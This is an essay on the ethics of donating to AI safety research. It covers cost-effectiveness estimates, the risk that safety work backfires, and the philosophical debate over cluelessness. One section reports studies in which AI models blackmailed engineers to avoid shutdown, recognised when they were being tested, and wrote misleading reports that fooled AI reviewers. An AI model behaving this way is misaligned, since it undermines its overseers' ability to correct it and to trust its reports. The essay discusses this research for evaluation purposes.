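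Governments exist partly to solve this problem, because they can make everyone pay. Jones ends by asking whether they should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. A citizen who accepts the case for more spending has a good reason to vote for such a tax. If the government instead collected 1% of everyone's income, someone earning $100,000 would owe $1,000 a year, as much as the fundraiser is asking for. She would have to pay it even if she had never heard of Tsimerman's institute, and officials would still have to decide whether to give the institute any of it.

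## When is a particular AI safety project effective enough to be required?

A donor who is asked to give $1,000 to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute has to judge the institute itself, because a field can deserve more money while one of its projects does not. For the gift to do what a fundraiser promises, seven things have to be true:

1. There is a real risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. The project's work bears on that risk.
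3. The team can do the work.
4. The results arrive in time, and the people who build AI use them.
5. The money pays for something that would not happen otherwise.
6. The project does not raise the risk by as much as it lowers it.
7. No other use of the money would do much more good.

The donor need not be certain that any of these conditions holds, but each doubt lowers the chance that they all do. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the work bears on the risk, and the same chance that the team can do it, that the results will come in time, and that her money will add something. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is one in 16. That chance can still be well worth $1,000 if the project would do a great deal of good, so a long list of conditions is no reason to refuse.

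The institute is a good choice if it meets all seven conditions, but the donor has a specific duty to fund it only if every other use of the money would be much worse.

Such a case is possible. Suppose an AI company has agreed to run a new safety test before releasing a model in March. The team building the test needs another $1,000 of computing time to finish it, and its usual funder has no money left this year. The donor then has good evidence for most of the list. If the test would also do far more good than malaria nets or any other project she could support, she ought to pay for it.

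A new institute for mathematics can't offer evidence like that, and belonging to the field of AI safety doesn't show that it is effective. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI systems. That is a sensible way to define a field, but a project can aim to reduce harm and fail. Their definition also covers work on bias and privacy, so a donor who gives because she fears extinction should check that the project addresses that risk.

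Timing is a particular problem for basic research. If Christiano is right that the risk of a takeover over the next year is about 10%, an institute that needs five years to prove anything useful cannot reduce that risk. But slow research may be valuable if the faster methods will eventually stop working. *Returning to ARC* discusses methods for monitoring AI systems and stopping them from acting maliciously. Even optimists expect these methods to break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out, and the methods may all fail at about the same point. If so, another similar project adds little protection against the most powerful systems, and a different approach could add much more.

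### A worked example

A donor can turn most of these conditions into a rough sum. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 5%, the world has spent $1 billion on AI safety so far, and each doubling of that total cuts the risk by a twentieth. The next $1 billion would then lower the risk from 5% to 4.75%. A gift of $1,000 is about 1.44 millionths of a doubling (slightly more than a millionth, because the first dollars in a doubling count for more than the last). So

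fall in risk = 5% × 5% × 1.44 millionths ≈ 3.6 in a billion.

With eight billion people alive, that saves about 29 lives in expectation. A malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 0.2 lives with the same money.

A sceptic could put the risk at 0.5%, think that a doubling removes only a thousandth of it, and expect that other funders would have provided four fifths of the money anyway. On those figures the gift saves about 0.01 lives, and the malaria charity saves about 17 times as many. This leaves out any good that the other funders do with the money the gift frees. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, although neither set of assumptions is absurd.

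| Assumptions | Expected lives saved by $1,000 | With a 30% chance of equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful case | 29 | 12 |
| Hopeful, but the risk is 0.5% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Hopeful, but others would have paid four fifths | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Hopeful, but a doubling removes only 0.1% of the risk | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All three changes | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Malaria charity | 0.2 | – |

If the research can only help, no single change makes the gift worse than the malaria charity. Even the lower risk and the replaced money together leave it at about 0.6 lives. But if a doubling removes only 0.1% of the risk, adding either the lower risk or the replaced money puts the malaria charity ahead. Much of the disagreement about AI safety donations is therefore about how much risk a doubling removes.

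Dividing the AI safety field's whole achievement by its budget is likely to overstate what additional funding would achieve. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to a similar calculation, which divided the chance that researchers avert disaster by the number of researchers. The commenter thought that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of 1,000, so one more person adds less than the average, and suggested assuming that each doubling of effort cuts risk by a fixed percentage.

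The average effect of past spending can be much larger than the effect of the next gift. If spending had grown from $1 million to $1 billion, roughly ten doublings, the hopeful assumptions imply that the risk fell from 8.3% to 5%. Each $1,000 would have lowered it by 33 in a billion on average, about nine times what the next $1,000 achieves. Gifts also become less valuable as the field grows. If the world had already spent $10 billion, the donor's $1,000 would save about three lives instead of 29.

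The last column of the table drops the assumption that research can only help and adds a 30% chance that it raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The expected value then falls to 40% of what it was (70% minus 30%), or to 10% if the harm would be twice as large as the benefit. If harm and benefit are equally large and equally likely, the gift has no expected value, however great the danger from AI.

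These calculations are for an average dollar spent on the field, and the institute may be much better or worse than average. The assumed cut per doubling already allows for projects that fail, so to avoid counting the same doubt twice, the donor should mark the institute down only if it seems more likely to fail than a typical project.

### Attempts with real numbers

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, which studies how to compare charitable causes, released a model that covers global health, animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations of values from those ranges. In most runs for a project meant to prevent extinction, the project makes no difference, because the catastrophe either never happens or happens despite the project. In a few runs the project prevents extinction, and in some others it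 causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

Under the model's default inputs, a very large AI project, costing at least $8 billion, had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, so the project had a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it. The default harm was only 30% as large as the benefit, so these inputs are more favorable than the table's last column, leaving 61% of the value instead of 40%.

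With these defaults, the project saved about 154 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with about 21 for a charity that just meets GiveWell's standard. But when the model gave extra weight to the chance of wasting money or doing harm, some of the AI project's results were negative, as low as −56. A donor may reasonably be cautious about gambles, and so could accept every input and still decline to fund the project. The inputs were also placeholders for a general tool, and Rethink Priorities did not present them as findings about any real project.

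When the model allowed for a very long future, the average result for projects to prevent extinction switched between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and settled only after billions of runs. Almost all of the expected value came from rare combinations, such as humanity surviving for a very long time and spreading quickly through space. Rethink Priorities warned that the expected value could be hugely negative if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread fastest.

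The organisation also drew up twelve scenarios for a $100 million project, counting only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. It judged three of the scenarios implausibly good, and in the other nine the expected cut in risk ranged from about 0.002 to 0.07 percentage points per $1 billion. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, that would save an expected 0.16 to 5.8 lives per $1,000, so the least favourable scenario is slightly worse than the malaria charity and the most favourable is nearly 30 times better. In the worked example, the hopeful case is a cut of 0.25 points per $1 billion, over three times as much as the best of the nine, and the sceptical case is far below the worst.

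Rethink Priorities now uses a newer version of the model to direct donations through its Cross-Cause Fund, which launched in May 2026 and distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. The fund combines 14 sets of moral and factual assumptions, some of which ignore the far future, and treats risk in several ways. It doesn't put everything into AI, partly because many AI projects are speculative and partly because the best opportunities in any area run out as funding increases. When it announced the fund, Rethink Priorities explained that a very cautious donor who gives even 1% weight to the distant future might avoid some funds because those funds could raise the risk of extinction.

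This model covers several items on the donor's list, but not all. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, it is hard to model one funder crowding out another because nobody has good data on what the other funder would have done. One bad project can also damage similar ones, and the organisation thinks this matters most for AI, where several groups are trying to influence policy in the same places. The model assumes that each further dollar does less good, but it doesn't distinguish a project that becomes less likely to succeed from one that becomes more likely to backfire.

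In any case, our donor could not use the model to decide whether to support the institute, because it compares whole funds and lets the funds choose the projects. Rethink Priorities is also less confident in how it divides money among the funds that work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war than in its other recommendations. Its *Frequently asked questions* points out that a cause that looks excellent overall can contain projects that do more harm than good.

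AI also affects the value of the alternatives. If advanced AI soon ends poverty, or kills everyone, a life saved from malaria this year is worth less than the usual estimate assumes. For reasons like these, the fund currently takes 40% off the value of work outside AI, a figure its researchers chose after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. With the same discount, the malaria charity in the worked example would save the equivalent of 0.12 lives instead of 0.2. The discount barely changes the comparison in the hopeful case, and in the sceptical case the charity is still about ten times better.

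In April 2026 a first-year university student in the United States estimated the value of one more AI safety researcher. The student was choosing between that career and starting a business to give the profits away, and posted the estimate on a forum for effective altruists. Like the worked example, the estimate assumed that each doubling of the field's total effort cuts risk by a fixed percentage, here 5%. It allowed for beginners producing less research than experienced colleagues, and for a 70% chance that someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job. It counted about 90 billion present and future people. The student concluded that the researcher would do as much good as someone giving an average of $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities.

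In May a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that one of the main inputs was wrong. The student had written that the group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75%, but its 2022 estimate was 25%. The post also cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 that did not exist. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could not say where the 0.75% had come from. The post stayed up, with a note that other numbers were probably wrong too and that the student now endorsed it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

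The mistake had made AI safety look less valuable, since the correct figure is 33 times higher. But two other inputs mattered about as much. A forum commenter had suggested the 5% cut per doubling, and the student said that nobody had measured it. Counting only the eight billion people alive now would also have divided the answer by 11. The estimate left out the possibility that safety work could do harm. One reader replied that people should not enter the field until they can explain how past safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it.

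### Does the research work?

Nobody can test directly whether a project prevents extinction, because that would require comparing history with and without the project. Researchers can measure more immediate results, such as whether a training method makes an AI model behave better. For a programme that trains researchers, an evaluator could compare the later careers of applicants who were narrowly accepted with those of applicants who were narrowly rejected. Either result would help a donor, but she would still have to guess how much the project lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

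Some of the best recent evidence is about alignment training, which tries to give a model good aims and habits. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies faced invented dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to train this behaviour out of Claude, Anthropic's own model. Training Claude on similar dilemmas improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate checks. Training it to advise *people* facing ethical dilemmas worked much better. This cut Claude's own misbehaviour on one test to about zero, although the training examples looked quite different from the test. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

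*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a related success. Before the usual alignment training, the researchers trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were meant to follow. Two models then given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced the kind of misbehaviour seen in the blackmail tests.

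But a similar idea worked poorly at OpenAI. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the company trained one model on documents about badly behaved AI and another on documents about well-behaved AI. The bad examples made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so its result doesn't refute the two successes, but it does show that a method can depend on details that nobody yet understands well.

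Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, was also cautious when he wrote about the priorities of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. He said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' result, because a few methods can carry over to new situations even if most do not. But a donor who hears about one success should not assume that the next project will also succeed.

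Good test results can also mislead. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a perfect 0% on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, but had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Training a model on cases like those in the test creates a similar problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier* explains that this can suppress the measured behaviour without removing the underlying fault, and that it makes the test less useful to everyone who relies on it afterwards. A project that trains models this way could report excellent results while leaving the world slightly worse informed.

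Reports of progress may be unreliable when AI does part of the research. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, describes AI systems that wrote up their work so persuasively that AI reviewers believed they had achieved things they had not. Some reviewers missed cheating they had been specifically told to look for. A donor impressed by a project's summary should find out whether a person with the right expertise has checked the work.

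This research shows that some safety methods change how models behave in situations they were not trained on, so it is hard to believe that safety work achieves practically nothing. But the evidence comes from existing models and fairly short tests, and we can't use it to estimate whether doubling the effort would remove 5% of the risk of extinction or 0.1%.

It also gives little information about what a private donor can buy. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for much of this research themselves and can apply a useful result to their own models. An outside institute has to persuade a company to adopt its results, so the donor should ask which companies have shown an interest. A small grant to an independent team that checks the companies' claims might achieve more than the same sum spent on another training method, because the companies have less reason to pay for criticism.

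Small donors can leave the choice of project to a specialist fund, but that doesn't produce better measurements of how much risk each project removes. From August 2022, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* took money from more than 2,000 donors and granted over $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Evaluators who recommended the fund could not observe how much its grants reduced risk, so they relied largely on evidence that it chose them carefully. Longview has since closed the fund to concentrate on advising major donors.

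### How safety work can make things worse

The most familiar danger is capability spillover, in which safety research helps make AI more powerful. The usual example is training models on human ratings of their answers. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI do what people want, but it later helped turn language models into popular commercial products. Money from customers and investors then paid for more powerful models. People disagree about whether this was bad overall, because the same method makes models refuse many harmful requests.

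Even a slight speedup in AI development can cancel a safety project's large benefit. On the hopeful assumptions, a $1 million project lowers the risk of extinction by about 3.6 in a million. Suppose that a year's delay in the arrival of dangerous AI would lower the risk by one percentage point by giving other people longer to prepare. The project then does more harm than good if it brings that AI forward by a little over three hours. The one-point figure is invented, but a popular technique could easily save developers more than three hours.

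Progress on safety can be hard to tell apart from progress in general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared many language models' scores on safety tests with a measure of their general ability. More capable models did better on a large share of the tests, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Other tests didn't follow this pattern. More capable models scored worse on safety in a test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, because they had more of that knowledge.

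A test can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with ability. If bigger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But companies will build bigger models without the donor's help, so she has no reason to pay for that improvement. She should ask whether a project makes a model safer than other models of the *same* ability.

A more radical argument comes from three philosophers. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, contend that safety measures may be dangerous even if they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her falling in the end, so it would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

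1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we should not do it.
5. So we should not provide AI safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The argument doesn't apply to safety in general, since a door lock doesn't make burglars more powerful. They treat the argument as a puzzle and invite others to find the faulty step, but they think it is surprisingly hard to answer.

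An optimist can reject the first step by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, so the climber may reach the top. Cappelen and colleagues give three replies. First, every safety system depends at some point on fallible people and devices. Second, near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than ordinary safety, while causing damage takes no precision. Third, even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

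These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain. If the yearly risk of a disaster falls quickly enough, there is a good chance that one never happens. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk for all time is about 2%. Whether real AI could become safer that quickly is an engineering question, and the climber example assumes that it can't by stipulating that she will fall.

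Another response is to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would work against very powerful AI, and point out that lost lives can't be restored. They also argue that limiting damage may postpone failures and so make them worse. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they would help the climber go higher and also give her something to grab when she slips. A good deal of AI safety work seems closer to handles than to chalk. A reliable way to shut down a system, for example, makes people more willing to use it but also helps when it goes wrong.

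A third response is to count the later disasters as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill far more people. But that would be an absurd reason to let the village die, because the town will be attacked either way. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that we can't be sure the later disasters will happen either way. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing small accidents could also make AI look safe, attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner.

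Whether preventing an early AI disaster saves lives overall depends partly on how people would react to it. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people, and there is a 5% risk of extinction later, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If the disaster frightened governments into reducing the later risk by more than 1/400, a disturbingly low threshold, preventing it would lead to more expected deaths than it avoided. But a disaster could also raise the later risk by starting an arms race or prompting a hasty response, and campaigners can press governments to act without one. Nobody has good enough evidence about these reactions to justify leaving people in danger in the hope that a disaster would serve as a warning.

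The argument is most convincing against measures that prevent minor failures and have no effect on the most powerful systems. A filter that blocks embarrassing chatbot replies may speed up sales while doing nothing to prevent an AI takeover. The argument is weaker against research on controlling systems much more capable than people, because that research is meant to work on systems powerful enough that a failure would be catastrophic.

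Tsimerman's institute would do that second kind of research if its mathematics applies to future systems at all. But a theory of how AI systems learn might also help companies train stronger ones. Before giving, the donor could ask whether the institute would hold back a result that helped developers more than it helped safety, and who would decide.

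## What must you do when you cannot tell whether a project helps?

A donor could ask the Mathematical AI Safety Institute every sensible question and still not know whether it would lower the risk from AI, raise it or leave it unchanged. If her duty depended on what would turn out best, she might not discover that duty until it was too late to act. But she can use another sense of "ought" to decide now.

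### A doctor and three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10 points, relief 8, and death −1,000. B and C then each have an expected value of −495, and Jill should obviously prescribe A.

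She should do this even though she *knows* that A isn't the best drug for him. Her duty is evidence-relative, meaning that it depends on the outcomes her evidence gives her reason to expect. It can't be a duty to choose whatever is most likely to be best, because A has no chance of being best. Tarsney adds in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the duty should allow for a person's limited ability to work out what her evidence shows. Her own confidence isn't enough to create a duty, so a donor who feels sure that a project will succeed because its founder is charming has no duty to fund it.

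Some philosophers, including G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, have held that what we ought to do doesn't depend on what we know. The way we give advice seems to support them. If a colleague who knows that B is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give him B", that sounds true. But the colleague's advice gives Jill new evidence, so the evidence-relative view also implies that she ought to give him B. Prescribing B before she had that evidence would have been reckless.

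A donor can therefore have a duty to fund a project that later fails. Suppose there is good evidence that giving a laboratory $1,000 has a 90% chance of saving ten lives, and she has no better use for the money. If she pays and a fire destroys the laboratory a week later, she still did what she ought to have done. Suppose instead that a stranger emails to say that $1,000 will let him finish a secret formula for safe AI. She does nothing wrong by deleting the message, even if the formula turns out to work.

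Jackson's case also has a close parallel in AI safety. Suppose one project would make AI much safer, another would spread a dangerous technique, and a donor can't tell which is which. She may have to buy malaria nets instead, even though she knows one of the projects would do more good. If the worst likely result were only wasted money, the gamble could be worth taking.

### Must the donor find out?

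If Jill has a quick test that would show which drug is the cure, she should use it before prescribing A. Acting on the evidence we have is a poor excuse when we could easily get better evidence. How much effort a donor must put into finding out whether a project helps depends on how likely the answer is to change her decision and how much good the change would do.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI safety project is sound, in which case $1,000 would save one life in expectation, and a 90% chance that it would achieve nothing. On average, the gift saves 0.1 lives. The same money spent on nets saves 0.2, so without further information she should buy nets. If she could learn the truth first, she would fund the project when it was sound and buy nets when it wasn't, which would save

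0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 lives.

Finding out whether the project helps saves an extra 0.08 lives, which would cost $400 through a charity that saves a life for $5,000. That may justify an afternoon of reading. The answer is worth only $20 for a $50 gift but $40,000 for a $100,000 gift, so a rich donor has a much stronger duty to inquire than someone giving a small amount. If the project in this example could save at most 0.1 lives even when sound, the donor would buy nets whatever she learned, so she would have no reason to look into it.

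Inquiry also takes up the project's time. If a hundred donors each ask for an hour with the director before giving $1,000, the institute loses more than two working weeks. Delay can do harm too. Stein (2023), in *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, discusses John Taurek's case in which six patients will die without a drug, and there is enough to save either one of them or the other five. Whoever has the drug can't keep the patients waiting while she thinks. Stein observes that effective altruists usually prefer acting to hesitating, but sometimes choose to do more research or save up money instead.

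A donor can use ignorance as an excuse, for example by leaving a report unread because she suspects it would show that she ought to give. If she then keeps her money, her choice may fit the evidence she has, but she had already done wrong by avoiding the report. Under McMahan's standard, what a donor must do depends on the evidence she can reasonably be expected to gather, which includes a report she could have read in an hour.

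She could also excuse herself by demanding proof that nobody can supply. Once further inquiry is no longer worthwhile, she has to choose on the evidence she has. Remaining uncertainty does not justify buying a coat if some gift clearly has a better expected result.

### Why is there no GiveWell for AI safety?

Most donors sensibly leave the investigation to someone else. GiveWell, for example, looks at the evidence for a charity's programmes, their cost-effectiveness, the charity's openness and what it would do with more money. GiveWell also publishes a list of its own mistakes, which the University of St Andrews' *What's bad about being good?* praises as helpful to donors.

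In the forum post *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of, for example, how much $10 million given to a particular organisation would reduce extinction risk by 2035. Michael Dickens answered that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates were possible, and Nuño Sempere had made some in 2021, but Dickens said they required made-up numbers and that changing those numbers would radically change the results.

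Claire Zabel, who then worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, said that estimates of AI safety work also go out of date quickly. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. By contrast, one study relevant to GiveWell took about eight years from start to publication, longer than most of the AI safety field had existed.

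People also have social reasons not to publish evaluations. Austin Chen of Manifund, which runs a website for funding such projects, pointed out that AI safety is a close-knit field where opinions travel by word of mouth, so publishing criticism takes a thick skin. He added that Open Philanthropy and Longview had little incentive to publish their analyses, since they would get their money anyway and publishing could only expose them to attack. By April 2026 Manifund had published a cost-effectiveness analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, but had no others on the way.

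Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates and offers personal advice to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, a hundred times our donor's gift. Small donors can use a fund such as Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, but they then need a way to judge that fund.

Stein suggests that donors should support only projects that are transparent and can be justified in public, though he grants that whether these safeguards work is an empirical question. A fund could meet this standard by publishing its reasons for each grant and its staff's ties to the people it funds. It could also predict what each grant will achieve and later report both the successes and the failures, since donors can learn very little from the successes alone.

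Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who know most about a project have often worked with its founders. A fund can have someone else decide in those cases. The donor should also check where the fund's money comes from. If the fund's largest supporter owns shares in an AI company, the donor may want to know whether the fund has ever paid for work that the company disliked.

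### When does a recommendation change the duty?

A recommendation is evidence that a project is sound only if the adviser is less likely to recommend bad projects than good ones. Suppose the earlier project, with its 10% chance of being sound, is recommended by a fund that recommends 80% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 100 similar projects, the fund would recommend 8 of the 10 sound ones and 18 of the 90 unsound ones, so a recommended project has an 8 in 26 chance of being sound, or about 31%. The gift now saves about 0.31 lives in expectation instead of 0.1, which is more than it would save if spent on nets.

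If the fund recommends 60% of sound projects and 40% of unsound ones, its recommendation raises the chance that a project is sound to only 14%, and the donor should still buy nets. A second fund's recommendation would help if that fund had assessed the project itself, but it would add almost nothing if both funds had asked the same professor.

The adviser must also have compared the options the donor is choosing between. A fund that looks only at AI safety may know which project in the field is best, but it has no special knowledge of whether that project does more good than malaria nets. Its recommendation could settle her choice between two AI safety projects without creating a duty to support either. She would have a specific duty to fund the recommended project only if a reliable adviser had compared it with the alternatives and found it much better.

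### The long-run effects of any act

No adviser can remove the deeper doubt about consequences we cannot foresee. Johann Kühberger told a fellow priest that as a boy he had saved a young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) uses the story to show how little the first results of an act may reveal about the rest. Given what he knew, Kühberger was plainly right to rescue a drowning child. But perhaps we are all in his position whenever we act, since we can foresee almost none of the consequences of what we do.

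James Lenman argued in 2000 that even tiny acts have enormous effects we can't foresee, which leaves us clueless about which acts have better consequences. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees that the effects are enormous. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children go on to change the world. We can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out exactly. If we toss a coin 10,000 times, stepping left for heads and right for tails, we end up on average about 80 steps from where we started, and the average distance grows with more tosses.

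Greaves thinks this is harmless for an evidence-relative duty, because for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they don't change the expected value of helping. Lenman objects that this relies on treating possibilities as equally likely whenever we have no evidence favouring one over another, a rule that leads to contradictions. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, the rule gives it a 50% chance of being red when we divide books into red and not red, and a much lower chance when we list every colour. Greaves replies that some narrower version of the rule must be right, because medical statistics would be useless without it.

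Other cases aren't symmetrical. They involve real arguments on each side and no agreed way to weigh them, which Greaves calls *complex* cluelessness. For example, saving children from malaria may make a population larger, because the children survive and have families, or smaller, because parents who expect their children to live have fewer of them. A larger population could strain the environment or produce more inventions. AI safety is also a good example, since research may make AI safer but also make powerful AI arrive sooner. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

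Mogensen concludes that in such cases we should use a set of reasonable probability estimates instead of one exact probability for each outcome. We should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on *every* estimate in the set. This maximality rule allows any act that no alternative beats on all of them.

Suppose that on one reasonable estimate, giving $1,000 to the institute would save 24 lives, but on another, which gives more weight to faster AI development, it would cause eight deaths. If spending the money on nets would save 0.2 lives on both estimates, the donor may choose either gift. But she must not buy the coat, which saves nobody, because nets are better than the coat on both estimates. So doubt about the institute doesn't change her duty to give, as long as some other gift is clearly good.

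Mogensen goes further and argues that the nets aren't clearly good either once we count all their effects. He compares them with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience, such as a day as Batman's sidekick. Nets save lives, but they might also very slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction, and on views that count all future people, even a tiny change could matter more than the lives saved. The maximality rule would then allow a gift to Make-A-Wish, and by the same reasoning it would allow the coat.

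Mogensen is also sceptical that the maximality rule would make attempts to shape the far future, including AI safety work, obligatory, though he says the question needs more study. Joe Horton defended the duty to give effectively partly by pointing out that good data was "readily available" to donors. Mogensen replies that no such data exists for attempts to shape the far future.

Greaves considers other rules for choosing with a set of estimates. A stricter one forbids any act that some alternative beats on even one estimate, so in a complex case every option may be forbidden. Under another, there is no fact about whether an act is permissible when the estimates disagree. None of these rules gives the donor a definite duty to fund the institute.

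### Replies to cluelessness

Under the maximality rule, if 999 reasonable estimates favour the nets and one favours Make-A-Wish, the donor may choose either, just as if the estimates were evenly split. Mogensen claims only that we can't rule out this rule. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but says he doesn't know how to defend them without playing down our uncertainty.

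Another reply is that the donor can have a single best estimate as long as she recognises how easily it could change. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) approaches the problem through this fragility. On such a view, a donor who thinks the institute is slightly more likely to help than to harm can act on that opinion, even if one good argument might reverse it tomorrow. This lets her decide, but a duty that could change so easily is a weak basis for telling someone that refusing to fund the institute is wrong.

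Greaves herself points out that ordinary decisions have the same structure. There are good reasons for and against having children or taking a new job, and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most of us choose without feeling paralysed. She suggests that either we worry too much about charity, or something else explains why charitable cases feel so troubling.

The debate has recently become livelier. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has written a series of essays that add *unawareness* to the problem, meaning that many consequences of our acts have never occurred to anyone. As Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, set it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

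1. Someone who cares equally about everyone is justified in preferring one act to another only if it has a higher expected value, in a broad sense.
2. When we understand the consequences too crudely, we shouldn't force ourselves to name an exact expected value or even a best guess.
3. We understand the total consequences of our acts that crudely, whether we use formal models or rules of thumb.
4. So concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other.

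DiGiovanni defends the second step by arguing that choosing one exact number over many others for no reason is arbitrary. A commenter called Arepo replied that exact probabilities work well in short-term decisions, and that there is no principled difference between those and long-term ones. That short-term success is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters can check short-term predictions and correct bad habits, which nobody can do with predictions about the year 3000. But DiGiovanni's conclusion is very hard to accept. A judge in a competition for replies to his essays noted that any plausible moral view has to say that we should save two drowning children rather than one. The competition drew 76 essays in August 2026, and none won the prize of up to $50,000 for settling the matter.

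DiGiovanni has also helped develop a way to decide despite this uncertainty. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose that we set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In one version, we leave out every person for whom we can't say which act is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. A child who would otherwise die of malaria is clearly better off with a net. If we can't say whether the net will be good or bad for the people living in 500 years, we leave them out. Jill and the passer-by at the pond can ignore the distant future in the same way.

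Kollin and colleagues accept that bracketing can lead to circular preferences, and that the version just described sometimes rejects an option that would turn out better in every possible situation. The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends that version in a competition entry, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, for starting from what happens to particular people. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to shape the distant one. But that doesn't rule out AI safety. If the danger is only a few years away and a project clearly lowers it, everyone alive now is better off. Bracketing counts against a project when the donor can't tell whether it lowers the danger.

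### How far ahead can predictions reach?

Tarsney asks the more limited question of whether the far future is too unpredictable to guide us even if we can assign exact probabilities and want to maximise expected value. There are reasons to think it is. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, and it is hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their actions over even a few centuries.

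In Tarsney's model, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on health programmes, which give people 10,000 more years of healthy life, or on reducing the risk of extinction. The second grant raises the chance that intelligent life from Earth still exists in a thousand years by a small amount, *p*. That benefit lasts only until something wipes it out. A later war could destroy the civilisation that the grant saved, or another intelligent species could arise and fill the gap that extinction would have left. If such events happen at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that the benefit has survived for *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). When the civilisation produces a constant value *v* each year, the grant is worth

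*p* × *v* ÷ *r*.

Tarsney sets *p* deliberately low. He assumes that if everyone on Earth spent the next thousand years working only on survival, they could raise the chance of it by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of all that work, so *p* is two in 100 trillion. If ten billion healthy people live on Earth, the formula favours the health programmes unless the events that wipe out the benefit happen less than once every 50 million years.

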